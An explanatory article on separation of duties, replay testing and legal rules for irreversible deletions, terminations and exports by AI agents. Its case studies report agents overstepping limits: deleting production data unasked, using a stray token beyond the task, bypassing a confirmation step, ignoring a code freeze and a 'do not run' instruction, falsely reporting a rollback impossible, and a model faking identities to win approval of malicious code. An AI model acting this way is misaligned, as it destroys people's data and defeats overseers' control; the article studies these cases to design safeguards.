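# Separation of duties and replay testing for irreversible actions by AI agents

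## Which actions of an AI agent cannot be undone?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. Companies connect agents to email, customer databases, payment systems and cloud servers, which lets the agents delete records, close accounts and send files to outsiders. Staff can repair some of the resulting mistakes with one command. Separation of duties and replay testing are two controls meant for the mistakes that staff cannot repair.

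### From proposal to effect

An agent's model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a structured request to a program, such as "delete customer 4817". Software around the model reads the request, attaches a credential and sends it to the service that keeps the customer records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats tool calls as the building blocks of agent behaviour because they are how a model's output affects the outside world.

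Until the software sends the request, the deletion is only a proposal, and anyone can drop it without consequence. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, distinguishes between sending a request, the lasting change on the remote service, and the business effect the task was meant to achieve, such as a customer paying once. One of these can happen without the others. Suppose an agent renews a subscription, the payment service takes the money, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives a timeout error and tries again, and the customer pays twice.

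Sah and colleagues ran 2,880 pairs of trials, each with one undisturbed run and one in which a confirmation was lost. Agents completed 83.5% of the undisturbed runs. In the pairs where the undisturbed run succeeded, agents reached a correct result only 46.7% of the time when the confirmation was lost. Plain retrying produced duplicate effects in 53% of the trials that used it. The agents ran on two small open models, but commercial models showed the same gap. An error message is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened, and a check on an irreversible action has to come before the request is sent.

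The service that receives an agent's request may check nothing beyond the caller's credentials. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API of the cloud host Railway has always run a change when an authenticated caller requests it. It treats an agent with a valid credential the same way as a deployment script with one.

### Degrees of irreversibility

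An irreversible action is one whose effect the organisation cannot undo at acceptable cost and in time to prevent the harm. "Acceptable" and "in time" make this a matter of degree:

- **One command undoes it.** An agent creates a file, and deleting the file restores the earlier state.
- **Undoing it costs something.** An agent books a ticket, and the airline charges a fee to cancel.
- **Only part of it comes back.** An agent deletes a customer from a payment system, and the history stays readable while the card details are gone.
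- **Nothing brings it back.** An agent deletes the only copy of a dataset.

Researchers disagree about whether a sent email is irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify it as "compensable" because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, irreversible, the highest of their five classes. Considering the specific harm resolves most of the disagreement, since a correction repairs a wrong meeting time but does nothing about an attached medical file.

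*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns degrees of reversibility into a score between 0 and 1. A domain expert lists what would reverse each tool's effect and assigns a confidence weight *w*. A step with an exact inverse scores *w*, or 0 if the inverse depends on a condition that does not hold. A step that can only be compensated for scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss, such as a cancellation fee. A step that uses something up for good, or acts on the outside world, scores 0. The whole sequence takes the score of its weakest step, so a single irreversible step reduces it to 0. With invented values of *w* = 1 and *l* = 0.3, booking a cancellable ticket scores 0.7, and the version that Kang and colleagues tested would refuse it because it refuses anything below 0.8. The score depends on the quality of the hand-written list, so a high score does not guarantee that an action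 can be reversed in practice.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is trying to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the acting party can already write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described an agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes. The agent could not undo the deletion, but the professor recovered the files through Dropbox, a file-storage service.

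AI agents are bad at judging whether their own actions can be undone. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how Replit's coding agent deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database in 2025 and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Vanlightly also describes the opposite error. Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder, proceeded as if it existed, and lost a user's files by trying to move them there one by one. When asked to reverse the moves, the agent could not find the files.

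Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to programs. By their labels, 333 tools change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 make irreversible changes. These labels are drafts. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and 75 ratings matched the drafts while 67 were higher. The labels also don't measure how often agents use each tool. Of the agent actions Anthropic observed, it judged only about 0.8% to be irreversible.

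### Deletions

A deletion is final once no copy remains that anyone can restore. Microsoft's *Recover from deletions* distinguishes a soft deletion, which suspends an object and keeps its properties for 30 days, from a hard deletion, after which staff must re-create and reconfigure the object. An organisation often doesn't find out whether it has a usable copy until it needs one.

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige* in autumn 2026, weeks before the premiere, and the backup had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a claim by a newspaper's unnamed sources that an AI agent deleted it. TV4 blames human error, according to Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026). Either way, the loss was only partly reversible, because editors could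 cut the season again from the surviving raw footage but the premiere moved to 2027.

### Terminations

"Termination" has four meanings that matter here, and the way back differs for each.

Reversing a dismissal or reviving an ended contract depends partly on the other party, who now has a reason to refuse. An employer can withdraw a dismissal, but by then the employee may have gone without pay, taken another job or stopped trusting the employer. Resuming a contract with another organisation requires that organisation's consent, perhaps at a new price.

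Terminating a customer account usually triggers other actions. Polar's *Delete Customer* says that deleting a customer from its billing service immediately cancels active subscriptions and revokes their benefits. It advises developers to use narrower calls when they want only one of those effects. *Delete a customer*, from the billing company Chargebee, likewise suggests cancelling or pausing a subscription when the aim is only to stop renewals.

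Terminating a computing resource stops a server or a running job. This can be trivial if the resource holds nothing of its own, but terminating a production server that has live customer data and no snapshot also deletes that data. Even a careful design may protect a deleted object but not the work in progress. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted machine-learning projects for 30 days, but any training job under way stops at once.

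An account termination can be reversed in the records without being fully undone for the people affected. Restoring an account after three days does not undo the three days its users spent without service.

### Exports

Backups cannot undo an export, because the original records are still in place. The harm comes from what other people now know or hold. A recipient may promise to delete the file, but the sender has no sure way to check, and nobody can make a reader forget. Waghmare and Sufi therefore let an organisation lower the class of other actions when it has a good recovery method, but never the class of a disclosure. For regulated data exports, where the law restricts sending data out of an organisation, system or country, a breach of the restriction is complete once the data arrives.

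Exports are also harder to recognise than deletions. An agent that has read customer records can leak some of them in the address of a web page it fetches, although fetching a page looks like reading. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard for this case. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats every later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. They applied the guard to recorded runs in which an attack on the agent had succeeded and the responsible action was identifiable. It would have paused that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a rule that only separates reading from writing. All 11 extra cases depend on counting web fetches as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added only nine requests for approval to the simpler rule's 1,895.

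### Making an action reversible beforehand

Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model or planner cannot reduce the harm from an irreversible step already taken. It helps to change the tools so that actions have an inverse by default or the irreversible step comes last. Several techniques do this for deletions.

*Soft deletion* moves an item to a holding area, while *delayed deletion* schedules its removal for later. Users who deleted a storage volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread from April, an employee confirms this to a customer asking for lost data. After an agent deleted the production database of another customer, PocketOS, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). The length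 of the delay also matters. Chargebee schedules a customer for permanent deletion "after a few minutes", which leaves a person little time to notice a mistake.

A *snapshot* is a copy of the state at one moment. The data-security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" function that uses snapshots to roll back an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code. Its general manager of AI, Devvret Rishi, warned in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside the organisation's control are harder to reverse. Even within the organisation, restoring a snapshot can erase work done after the mistake, and the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, the more work is at risk. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague edited a file after an agent had, and restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the versions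 saved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits touched the same line, the merge procedure stopped and left the file unchanged.

*Separately held backups* guard against a deletion that removes both the original and the copies stored with it. A backup gives little protection against an agent whose credential can delete it. At Railway, the deletion call cascaded to the volume's backups and made them appear unavailable to the customer, though the company recovered the PocketOS data. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

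Any method for undoing an agent's actions needs to be tested before it is relied on. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for rollback to be a tested procedure, with stricter controls on any side effect that cannot be reversed. Interfaces should also show users what cannot be undone. The design in *Task-State Governance* (2026) does this by marking, in the undo dialog, the steps that undo will not repair.

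These techniques fail for exports. A delay helps only by holding a message before it is sent, while it is still a proposal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that every rule permitting an action also name a compensating action, but acknowledges that no action can reverse a sent email.

Legally required erasure cannot be undone because it is meant to be permanent. A grace period can postpone the erasure, but the erasure is not complete while a copy remains in a recovery folder. Polar's ordinary deletion keeps customer information for past orders, while a separate setting anonymises personal data for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. An agent can therefore err by destroying data the company needed or by keeping data the company had to erase.

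### One call in two systems

Suppose an agent removing duplicates from a customer list deletes a customer who is not a duplicate and pays every month. Whether the deletion can be undone depends on the system. Microsoft's user directory keeps a deleted user's resources in a temporary container for 30 days, while the payment company Stripe provides no recovery period for its *Delete a customer* call.

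| Moment | With a 30-day recovery period | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The call runs | The account is suspended; its mailbox and licences move to the container | Active subscriptions end and the card details disappear |
| Staff notice on day 3 | A restore brings back the account, mailbox, licences and group memberships | Staff create a new customer, ask for the card again and set up a new subscription, using the old record as a guide |
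| Staff notice on day 31 | The account is gone, and not even the provider's support staff can restore it | The same work as on day 3, with more billing lost |

The agent sends much the same request in both cases, the word "delete" and an identifier, so a person who saw only the request could not tell which column applied. Microsoft's *Permanently delete an item (directory object)* also documents a second call that empties the container early, so the 30-day recovery period protects customer 4817 only if the agent has no permission to make that call.

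Separation of duties means that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. It is used to decide whether one live action, such as deleting customer 4817, goes ahead. Replay testing means rerunning recorded cases with real effects blocked, to examine beforehand how an agent behaves in such cases.

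## Why should an agent not approve its own irreversible actions?

An agent that decides to delete something and holds a credential to do it is approving its own action, even if nobody intended this. Several deletions reported since 2025 happened this way. The best documented was at PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms. Both the founder and the cloud provider published accounts of it.

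### The PocketOS deletion

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane gives his account of what happened. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud host, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

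To do that, it needed an API token, a string that works as a password for programs. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it to send a single request containing only the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway ran the command without asking for confirmation, and within nine seconds it had deleted the volume, which held the production database.

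Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, lists narrower tokens that cover one workspace, one project or one environment, and says that this token covered the whole account, the broadest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts may be largely right, because the narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, and part of Crane's complaint is that tokens don't limit which operations the holder can perform. A token for changing one project's domains could apparently still delete that project's volumes.

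Crane first concluded from Railway's documentation that the backups had been deleted with the volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware reported that Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab mentions "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site, but does not say which copy the staff used. The deletion was effectively irreversible for PocketOS because the recovery came after the weekend's harm.

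The request contained an opaque identifier and nothing to show that the volume was in production, so a separate approver would have needed more information. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An approver who looked up the identifier would have found a production database and had good reason to refuse, since the task was about staging. The system would also have had to prevent the agent from bypassing the approver. Railway's dashboard already had a confirmation step for deletions, but the agent called an older endpoint without one.

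Replay testing could have exposed the tendency only if the rerun had included both a credential mismatch and a stray token for the agent to find. The agent's attempt to delete a volume would then have been the warning, even if a simulated Railway had refused it. Crane quotes an early response from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper: "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of a model's behaviour. The ones Abdelwahab describes cover Railway's own assistant, which works through a specific set of tools, but PocketOS was using another company's agent.

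### Replit, Claude Code and a television season

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of records for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Those details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

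An approver could have refused the database command without understanding it, because it changed production data during a freeze. By the agent's later account, its instructions required human approval, so Lemkin was nominally the approver, but the agent could run the command without him. Replaying earlier sessions on a throwaway database, with the freeze instruction added, might have shown whether the agent obeyed it. A permissions check would have found the underlying fault with less work, since an agent in development had no need to write to production. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Masad announced an automatic separation of the development and production databases "to prevent this categorically".

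The report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrongly deleted 48,000 files rests on one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays the developer's figures of 48,218 files in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest version. The developer had asked the agent to repair copies of some files without touching the originals. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test folder containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. While clearing the test folder, the agent followed the junctions into the live files. It deleted about 55,550 files, when the developer had wanted only some 7,300 of them gone. The deletion also destroyed the Git version history that might have been used to restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI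 coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that Reddit users criticised the lack of a remote backup.

An approver who read only the command would probably have allowed it, because clearing the test folder was part of the job. A list of the files to be deleted would have revealed the fault, because it would have been more than seven times as long as it should have been, and most of the files were outside the test folder. Replaying the ten good jobs would not have revealed the fault unless one of them involved a junction. Rerunning the eleventh on the same computer could have deleted the live files, because a copied junction can still point to them.

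The fourth case, TV4's lost season of *The Challenge Sverige*, may not involve an agent. Unnamed sources blamed an agent that they said the production company, Mastiff, had let into its server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reports that TV4 at first called the cause unclear, then said its investigation had found "the human factor" and "not AI". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports the denial. The case is weak evidence about agents because the anonymous sources and the internal investigation disagree about the cause.

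Separation of duties would have helped whether a person or an agent deleted the edit. An approver would have seen a request to remove a finished season weeks before its premiere on 22 November, and could have asked whether the backup worked. Replay testing would have been irrelevant if a person was responsible. In either case, a trial restore was missing.

### The argument for separation

Agents make mistakes, including agents built on the best models of their day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user inside the company who authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When the model could not find those names where it looked, it cleaned up machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killing active processes and perhaps destroying unsaved work. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continue recorded coding sessions in a simulation. The newer model more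 often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low, but a company cannot count on the next model being more careful than the last.

Bad intent also occurs, and it can come from outside the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. On OpenAI's test of known attacks through search and function calls, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.697 out of 1 for robustness and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. The defences have improved a good deal, but some attacks still work. OpenAI's monitor has a category for severe actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan of the model's own, but OpenAI has not observed GPT-5.6 Sol taking any.

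If an agent selects the target, approves the deletion and sends the request, a single mistake is enough to lose the data, because no one else checks its decision. Asking the agent to confirm adds little, because the same model answers with the same mistaken assumption. The PocketOS agent was acting as though the volume belonged to staging, and asking it "are you sure?" would have given it no new information. Crane complains that Railway did not make the caller type "DELETE", but an agent can type that as easily as a person can. Crane's list of demands therefore includes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. An agent can also make a wrong decision worse by acting further on it, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

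A second party helps only if it is independent, informed and able to refuse. An approver who knows only what the agent reports will inherit the agent's errors, and a deceptive agent can exploit that dependence. TechTarget mentions a cybersecurity test, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which an Anthropic model created fake online identities to help persuade a developer to approve malicious code. The approver therefore needs facts from a source that the agent does not write. Independence also requires different weaknesses, because two checkers who tend to miss the same errors give less protection than two who tend to miss different ones.

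The cases above show what goes wrong without the other two conditions. An approver who saw only the identifier at PocketOS, or only the bare command in the Claude Code case, would have lacked the information needed to decide. At Replit, the human approver could not refuse because the agent could act without his consent.

These premises imply that a well-placed second party can stop some actions that a single party would carry out, but not that any second party can. Separation of duties also doesn't help when the original order is wrong and both parties accept it, as when a manager gives the agent and the approver the same mistaken list of customers to delete.

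### Two keys and two clerks

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the idea its classic form for computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of their eight design principles, *separation of privilege*, is that where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. They credited the observation to Roger Needham and gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. If different holders have the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed the holders to be people, organisations or programs, so the principle does not in itself require a human approver.

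Two of their other principles apply to PocketOS. *Least privilege* gives each program only the access its job requires, and a token for managing domains that could also delete databases violated it. *Complete mediation* requires a check on every access, so a confirmation step in the dashboard is not enough if another route to the same deletion skips it.

David Clark and David Wilson built a security model around separation of duties in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses cared more about integrity, which means keeping records correct despite error and fraud, than about secrecy, the main concern of military policy. In their example, a purchase involves authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. A clerk who does all four can order from a fictitious company and pay it for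 goods that never arrive. If a different person does each step, they would have to conspire to commit the same fraud.

Their model lets a computer enforce this. The system keeps a list of permissions, each naming a user, a program the user may run and the data the program may touch. Users can change protected data only by running certified programs, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. Someone also has to certify that the list keeps conflicting duties apart.

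For customer 4817, the list might let an agent run the program that files deletion requests and a staff member run the program that carries them out. The agent could then file any number of requests but could not carry them out itself. At PocketOS, by contrast, one token was enough to run every operation on the account.

Clark and Wilson accepted that separation of duties fails when employees collude. As one remedy, they suggested choosing the people for an operation at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together. This works for people, who have their own interests and blind spots, but two copies of one model can make the same mistake without conspiring.

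### Why a rule in the prompt is no substitute

Developers often try to get the same protection by writing rules into the prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave. PocketOS had such rules, and the agent later quoted one that forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. The agent had instead sent a web request to a cloud host, which the rule's purpose clearly covered but its wording did not.

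OpenAI attributes much of its coding models' misbehaviour to overeagerness and to a permissive reading of instructions, in which the models treat an action as allowed unless the user has "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" it. Under that reading, whoever writes the rules would have to foresee every harmful action. Other parts of the prompt can also weaken the rules' effect. OpenAI found that the problem can be more pronounced when the system prompt stresses persistence.

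Even a perfectly worded rule can fail, because the model that applies it is the same model whose mistakes it is meant to catch. An agent that mistakes a production volume for a staging one will apply the rule to the wrong facts. Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". They do reduce harm, and OpenAI deployed earlier models with extra cautionary prompts to keep them from overwriting users' work. But agents still break prompt-only rules at a measurable rate. The PocketOS agent's "confession" shows that it could recite its rules after the deletion, but it is poor evidence of why the agent broke them, because the model produced that explanation on request.

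A restriction enforced outside the model works even when the model misunderstands what it is doing. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when the user had given the agent full access, with no sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what a program can touch) and no automatic review. The model tried to point the variable that names the user's home folder to a temporary directory, then deleted the home folder by mistake. A prompt rule against deleting home folders would have helped little, because the agent was trying to delete something else. A sandbox that blocked access to the home folder would have prevented the loss.

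Restrictions enforced outside the model can also have defects. Crane, who had a grievance against Cursor when writing, reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit an agent to reading until the user approves. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. But engineers can find a bug like this, fix it and test the fix, which they cannot do with a model's interpretation of a sentence.

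### The objection from speed

Companies use agents largely because they are fast, and requiring a person to approve every step slows them to human pace. Watching an agent and stopping it when something looks wrong is not a realistic alternative. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the Claude Code deletion took 103 seconds.

The usual reply is that separation should apply only to irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that these made up about 0.8% of the agent actions it observed. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to judge each one. Reviewing everything would take more than 33 hours. At Anthropic's estimated rate, eight of the actions would be irreversible, and reviewing only those would take 16 minutes, far less than a weekend spent rebuilding bookings from emails.

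The reply weakens as the number of agents grows. A company with 100 such agents would need almost 27 hours of review a day, or three to four full-time staff. Some agents also take more irreversible actions than others, and an agent that removes duplicate customers may take few actions of any other kind. Reducing the number of irreversible actions makes more sense for such work than hiring reviewers. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". With a 48-hour hold, an agent can request deletions at full speed, and an approver reviews only those about to become final. Railway also lets users collect changes to a project and review them as one list before any takes effect. This saves time, but reviewers may read a list of 500 deletions less carefully than a single request.

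Some actions cannot wait for an approver. If an attacker has taken over a server, for example, delay lets the attacker do more damage. An organisation can approve a narrow, reversible emergency action in advance, such as disconnecting the server and keeping its disk. Erasing the disk can then wait until a second party approves it.

Recognising the small class of actions in the first place is harder. The PocketOS agent typed a web request at a command line, the same general-purpose tool it could have used to list files or run tests, rather than calling a tool named "delete volume". A check that sorted actions by tool name would have had to stop every command or none. The check has to examine what a request will do, or run at the service that carries out the request, where Railway has now put its 48-hour delay.

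## What do laws and standards ask for before a deletion, a termination or a data export?

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general law requiring a person to approve an AI agent's irreversible actions. Legal duties depend on the kind of action and whom it affects. For example, an agent may need a human decision before it suspends a courier's account, but no statute prohibits it from deleting a company's own product designs.

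The texts also differ in legal force. Law is enforced through fines or court orders. Formal standards bind only the organisations that a statute or contract requires to follow them. Guidance from regulators and cloud companies binds nobody, but it deals with AI agents most directly.

### Deletions

The most detailed rules on who may delete what are in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must apply it, and many companies adopt it by choice or because a customer's contract requires it. NIST issued Release 5.2.0 in August 2025, mainly to make software updates and patches more secure (NIST, 2025).

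The catalogue's control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access rights to match. NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, so AC-5 covers deletions only if the organisation lists them. NIST's commentary adds that the staff who administer access rights should not also administer audits. Applied to an agent, this means a credential for changing permissions should not also allow changes to the log.

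AC-3(2) is stricter because it requires dual authorization, in which two authorised people must approve a command before it runs. The organisation again decides which commands the control covers. The commentary in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and warns that dual authorization can be risky where public safety needs an immediate response.

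Three further controls apply dual authorization to particular kinds of data:

- **Backups.** CP-9(7) requires two qualified people to delete or destroy them. According to myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, both need enough expertise to judge whether the deletion follows the organisation's policies.
- **Storage media.** MP-6(7) requires two technically qualified people to wipe a disk or other medium. The commentary at myctrl.tools gives a second reason for the pair, which is to guard against false claims that someone has done the wiping.
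- **Audit records.** AU-9(5) requires two approvers to move or delete them, in the apparently older wording of Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION*.

Had CP-9(7) covered the PocketOS backups, the agent's credential could not have reached them without two people's consent.

These controls are weaker in practice than their wording suggests. NIST sorts systems by the harm a failure could do and gives each level a baseline, a default set of controls. The moderate and high baselines include AC-5, but no baseline includes any of the four dual-authorization controls. An agency can therefore meet the high baseline with a single approver for every deletion. NIST's separate requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information include dual authorization for "critical or sensitive" operations, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*. These enhanced requirements bind a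 contractor only if an agency writes them into the contract.

NIST also wrote the controls for human staff. The commentary on dual authorization refers to "two authorized individuals", so an agent's proposal plus one person's approval probably does not satisfy it. AC-5 is looser because its commentary allows separation among "individuals or roles", and an organisation could assign one of those roles to an agent.

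NIST plans to settle such questions in overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular technology. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but NIST had posted neither when it updated this project page on 20 October 2026. (The name follows an executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) NIST's January outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), places agents in the last of five planned volumes and gives 2027 as the expected completion date for the series. The overlays will be voluntary for most users, who NIST says may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

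The GDPR, the European data protection law that has applied since May 2018, addresses mistaken deletions through a duty to recover data. It treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a data breach, which the company may have to report to a regulator. Article 32 requires security suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore data promptly after an incident and regular tests of whether the security measures work. It does not require anyone to approve a deletion. A company with a tested backup may therefore comply without an approver, and having two approvers would probably not make up for a backup that has never worked.

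### Deletions that the law requires

Delaying some deletions is also a risk. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require a company to erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data. Article 12 gives the company one month to tell the person what it has done, with up to two more months for complex or numerous requests. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days, which they can extend once by another 45.

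Within those limits, an approver should still check that the request comes from the customer, that the agent has found the right record, and that no other law requires the company to keep part of it. Article 17 exempts data that a company has a legal duty to retain, such as invoices it must keep under tax law.

A company can miss a deadline through a series of delays that would each have fit within it alone. Suppose customer 4817 asks for erasure on 1 March, and the company must report on its action by 1 April. The request waits a week for approval, until 8 March, and the system then keeps the deleted record recoverable for 30 days, so the data isn't gone until 7 April.

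The UK's Information Commissioner's Office accepts that erased data may remain in a backup until the system overwrites it, provided the company puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime. A company could treat customer 4817's record similarly, removing it from live systems as soon as the approver agrees and keeping a locked copy for a few days in case the agent chose the wrong person. Keeping the record for 30 days in a recycle bin that any administrator can open is harder to defend.

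The approval queue therefore needs to enforce a deadline for erasure requests, but not for deletions that an agent proposes on its own initiative. A proposal to remove a suspected duplicate, for example, can wait indefinitely, and the only harm is some clutter. For an erasure request, the system should show the approver the legal deadline and pass an unanswered request to someone else well before that date.

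### Terminations

Among binding laws, the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps, comes closest to a flat ban on automated termination. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate such a person's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being", as must any other decision that does equivalent harm.

An agent can still collect the evidence and recommend a suspension. The Directive requires one human decision-maker and does not mention a second. It also does not specify how much thought a decision needs, so it is unclear whether a manager who confirms 200 recommended suspensions in ten minutes complies. Article 10(2) gives some indication of what lawmakers intended, since it requires that the staff who oversee a platform's automated systems have the competence, training and authority to override them, and forbids the platform to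 punish them for doing so.

The requirement also covers suspensions, so a human must decide each one. A platform therefore cannot authorize an agent in advance to lock couriers' accounts temporarily, as it could authorize an emergency measure on a server.

Other duties apply after the platform has decided. Where an automated system took or supported the decision, Article 11 requires the platform to give written reasons by the day a suspension or termination takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. For breaches of these data-protection duties, Article 24 caps fines at the GDPR's maximum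 of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

All this depends on national law, because a directive generally binds private companies only after a member state has transposed it into its own legislation. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that all but four states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the laws by 1 December and that about half of the other 24 states were still debating theirs. The fourth state appears to be Lithuania, based on the country tags on Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The European Commission urged the rest to transpose the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively",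 according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Until they do, a food-delivery company may need a human decision to suspend a courier in Milan but not in a country that is late.

Article 22 of the GDPR is wider in scope but has more exceptions. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a bank account would probably qualify, but losing a music subscription probably would not. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result. That intervention can come after the account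 has closed, so it is a remedy rather than an approval step. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article to make the contract exception easier to use.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved. European data protection authorities have advised that the person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to close an account could count as the decision if staff almost always follow it.

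National employment law mostly governs the procedures for ordinary dismissals, and the Directive does not change them. For a customer account like number 4817, only Article 22 is likely to apply, and only if the closure affects the customer seriously enough.

### A two-person rule in binding law

The EU's AI Act requires dual authorization for a different kind of action. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by matching faces against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025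 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

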